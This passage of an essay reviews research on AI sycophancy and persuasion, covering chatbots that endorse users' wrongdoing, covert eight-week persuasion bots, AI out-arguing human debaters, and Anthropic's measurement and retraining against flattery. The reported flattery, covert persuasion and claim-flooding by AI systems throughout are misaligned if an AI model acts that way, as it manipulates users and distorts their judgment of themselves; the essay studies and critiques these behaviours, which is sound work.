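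### Flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 AI models with people. On average, the models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, because people approved of none of the cases in one of the three test sets. That set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and the forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also approved 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature.

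The 47% covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such replies to 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it endorsed well under half of the full set. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the models still approved far more often than people when the researchers counted the remaining replies in other ways. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and developers have released many newer models since.

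Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. About 1,600 of them imagined being in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

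In the live chats, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than people whose chatbot disapproved. They were also 10% less willing to repair the conflict by apologizing, improving the situation or changing their own behavior. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair fell by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Participants in those disputes also wrote a letter to the other person, in which half of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

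People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions was 13% higher. This is evidence that approval is rewarding. But a reinforcer must make a behavior more frequent, and the researchers recorded only people's stated intention to return, which they may not have acted on.

Each participant had a single session, and nobody checked whether those who intended to apologize did so. Even if participants had come back the next day, this would have shown only that the chatbot's approval rewards people for using it. Lasting training would mean that people had started to handle their quarrels differently and kept doing so without the chatbot.

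*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports another experiment, with 600 people, a quarter of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with a human adviser and some with no one. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money.

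Cheng and colleagues also found some evidence on whether approval works as a reward or as a reason for people to think they behaved well. In one experiment, they wrote some replies in a warm, friendly style and others in a neutral one. The style made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Reward alone doesn't easily explain this, since warmth should make approval more rewarding. Flattery also had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, which would make sense if they took its approval as evidence that they had behaved well. But they rated the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, so its agreement may have made it seem objective.

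Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not weaken its effect on their judgment either, although they trusted the AI less. This fits Rob Brooks's suggestion that people respond socially to a talking machine even when they know it is one, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that an argument is convincing whoever makes it.

Two features of the experiments limit what they can show about shaping. The comparison chatbot disapproved of the user rather than staying neutral, so the difference could come from praise, criticism or both. Each chatbot also kept to its verdict whatever the user said, whereas a trainer who wanted someone to apologize less would respond warmly to each sign of stubbornness and coolly to each sign of regret.

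### People who believe they are training an AI

People may also change while training a machine. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything, so she can punish a stingy proposer only at her own expense. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people.

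The researchers told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI, and reminded them with a picture of a webcam. These participants rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others did, but responded to fair offers the same way. Participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. In a second experiment, people made the same sacrifice to train an AI that only others would meet, so they weren't just trying to get better offers for themselves later.

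The same researchers reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university in St. Louis. After the first session, the researchers invited people back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had previously trained an AI still acted as if they were training it, and Treiman and colleagues concluded that the behavior had become a habit.

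The AI did not shape these people in the behaviorist's sense, because it did not reward them for turning down bad offers. Their behavior began to change when the researchers told them they were training an AI. They then acted as trainers, punishing offers they disliked. This fits Fleischman's description of people as intuitive behaviorists, except that she thinks people mostly train each other without noticing, and these participants knew what they were doing. Habit may explain why the behavior persisted, but people may also have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or decided that unfair offers deserve rejection.

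The result also complicates the idea that users' ratings make chatbots more flattering. People who knew they were training an AI held it to a higher standard, even at a cost to themselves. Users who give a pleasant reply a thumbs-up may not be thinking about training, so reminding them that their ratings help train the next version might make them reward flattery less. But flattery, such as excessive praise for one's own poem, is harder to recognize than an unfair split of $10.

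### Persuasion by argument

Much of the best evidence that chatbots change people comes from studies of argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on opinion, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

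| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

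People rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood. The larger drop for arguments and learning points toward persuasion rather than shaping. Being pleasant may still have helped, since the ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood also fell. But the AI had a fixed position to argue for, and the researchers did not have it reward people for moving toward that position.

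Conversations with AI can also change what people do. In a further experiment, people talked about the charity Save the Children with an AI or a professional fundraiser, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI about 21 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which AI's effects on opinions and on actions were uncorrelated, so measuring changes in opinion is a poor substitute for measuring behavior.

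Most of the persuasive effect fades over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on people's new decisions about donating.

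Most of these effects came from brief encounters, and someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same argument many times. Behaviorists would also expect a habit built by occasional reward to outlast the effect of one good argument, but the follow-ups cannot test this because nobody was rewarding the participants in the meantime.

### Does hidden influence work better?

Fleischman suggests that shaping may work better when the other person doesn't notice it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment, seems at first to show the opposite. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot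 and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, which compare a change with how much people's views normally vary, the open conversation had about ten times the effect.

But the two chatbots differed in more than openness. The covert one had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open one had a whole conversation devoted to it. That conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a long political argument. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the journalism researcher Felix Simon (2026) similarly argues that turning persuasive ability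 into real influence may be hard.

A better test of secrecy keeps the chatbot the same and changes only what people know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) did this with 1,500 people, who discussed British policies with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The researchers presented the chat as campaign outreach, so people who saw no disclosure could have guessed its purpose, and the effect of real secrecy may be larger. A short warning before the chat also gave people some protection in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

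Together, these experiments suggest that arguments are more effective when the persuader's purpose is hidden, which supports Fleischman's reasoning about resistance. They also suggest that a persuader who stays hidden gets fewer chances to argue. Knowing that the speaker is a machine seems to matter less than knowing its purpose, since flattery worked equally well in the *Science* experiments whether people believed it came from an AI or a person.

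None of this directly tests covert shaping, because every chatbot in these political experiments used arguments. A covert argument still has to mention the policy, and a user who disagrees can notice it and respond. A reward can be as slight as replying more warmly to one remark than to another. A chatbot would also have many more opportunities to reward than to argue, because it can respond warmly or coolly to almost anything a user writes. Covert rewards could therefore be more effective than covert arguments, or they could be too weak to matter.

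### Flattery in everyday use

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines how often the company's chatbot flatters people. Anthropic randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, then filtered for unique users, leaving about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of those requests for guidance, but in 25% of the ones about relationships and 38% of the ones about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

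Anthropic's result doesn't show that Claude flatters much less than the models in the *Science* paper, which sided with the user in 51% of disputes. Other people had judged the user to be wrong in all of those disputes, while Anthropic counted every kind of personal question and defined flattery differently. Anthropic also used a version of Claude as the grader, although staff checked a small sample of its decisions.

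Claude flattered users in 18% of conversations where they pushed back on what it had told them, and in 9% of those where they did not. If a user objects and Claude then agrees with him, the agreement may reward him for objecting. To find out whether he objects more often afterward, researchers would need to follow him across many conversations, which a sample of unique users doesn't allow. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next.

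Anthropic used these findings to retrain its models. It wrote artificial conversations in which users discussed relationships and pushed back in the ways that had led Claude to flatter them. The model produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behavior. Anthropic then tested new models by giving them the openings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and having them continue. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

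Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the improvement came from the new training, because much else changed between the two models. Still, the method shows how a developer can avoid relying on users' approval. A grader that applies written principles has no feelings for flattery to appeal to, though it can have its own biases.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of shaping would vary when a chatbot gives praise and measure behavior after the praise stops. Suppose several thousand students use a chatbot for homework over three months. The researchers could encourage them to try a problem before asking for the answer, a behavior that is harmless and easy to count. They would randomly assign each student to one of four praise schedules.

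| Schedule | When the chatbot praises the student |
|---|---|
| Constant | After every attempt |
| Occasional | After about one attempt in three, chosen at random |
| Unrelated | As often as a matched student on the occasional schedule, but at times unrelated to attempts |
| None | Never |

After two months, the praise would stop for all students, and the researchers would keep counting attempts for another month. If praise shapes behavior, students on the occasional schedule should make more attempts than those on the unrelated schedule, who get just as much praise. If the unrelated schedule works equally well, praise may just make students enjoy using the chatbot. Once praise stops, students on the occasional schedule should also keep making attempts for longer than those on the constant schedule, as gamblers do with slot machines. The researchers would have to include students who gave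 up on the chatbot, since those who remain may be the ones who most enjoy praise.

Because praise can also persuade, the researchers could tell some students that it is automatic and doesn't reflect the quality of their work. They could tell others that it is meant to get them to try problems first, which would test whether people resist shaping when they recognize it. Students who want to become more independent may welcome the help, so the researchers should ask about their goals beforehand.

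Earlier studies have used each part of this design. Velez and colleagues ran a specially built chatbot for eight weeks, and Treiman and colleagues measured people's choices after the reason to change them was gone. Scientific American describes research from Helena Matute's laboratory at the University of Deusto in Spain, in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept its bias after they stopped using it.

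A positive result would show that chatbots can train people, but people's general ability to learn could explain that. To test the evolutionary part of Fleischman's theory, researchers could give identical praise through different personas, such as a parent-like tutor and a friend of the student's own age, and compare children with adults. If she is right about parental praise, the parent-like tutor's advantage over the friend should be largest among the youngest students. The researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that children respond this way because they have had more recent practice at pleasing parents and teachers.
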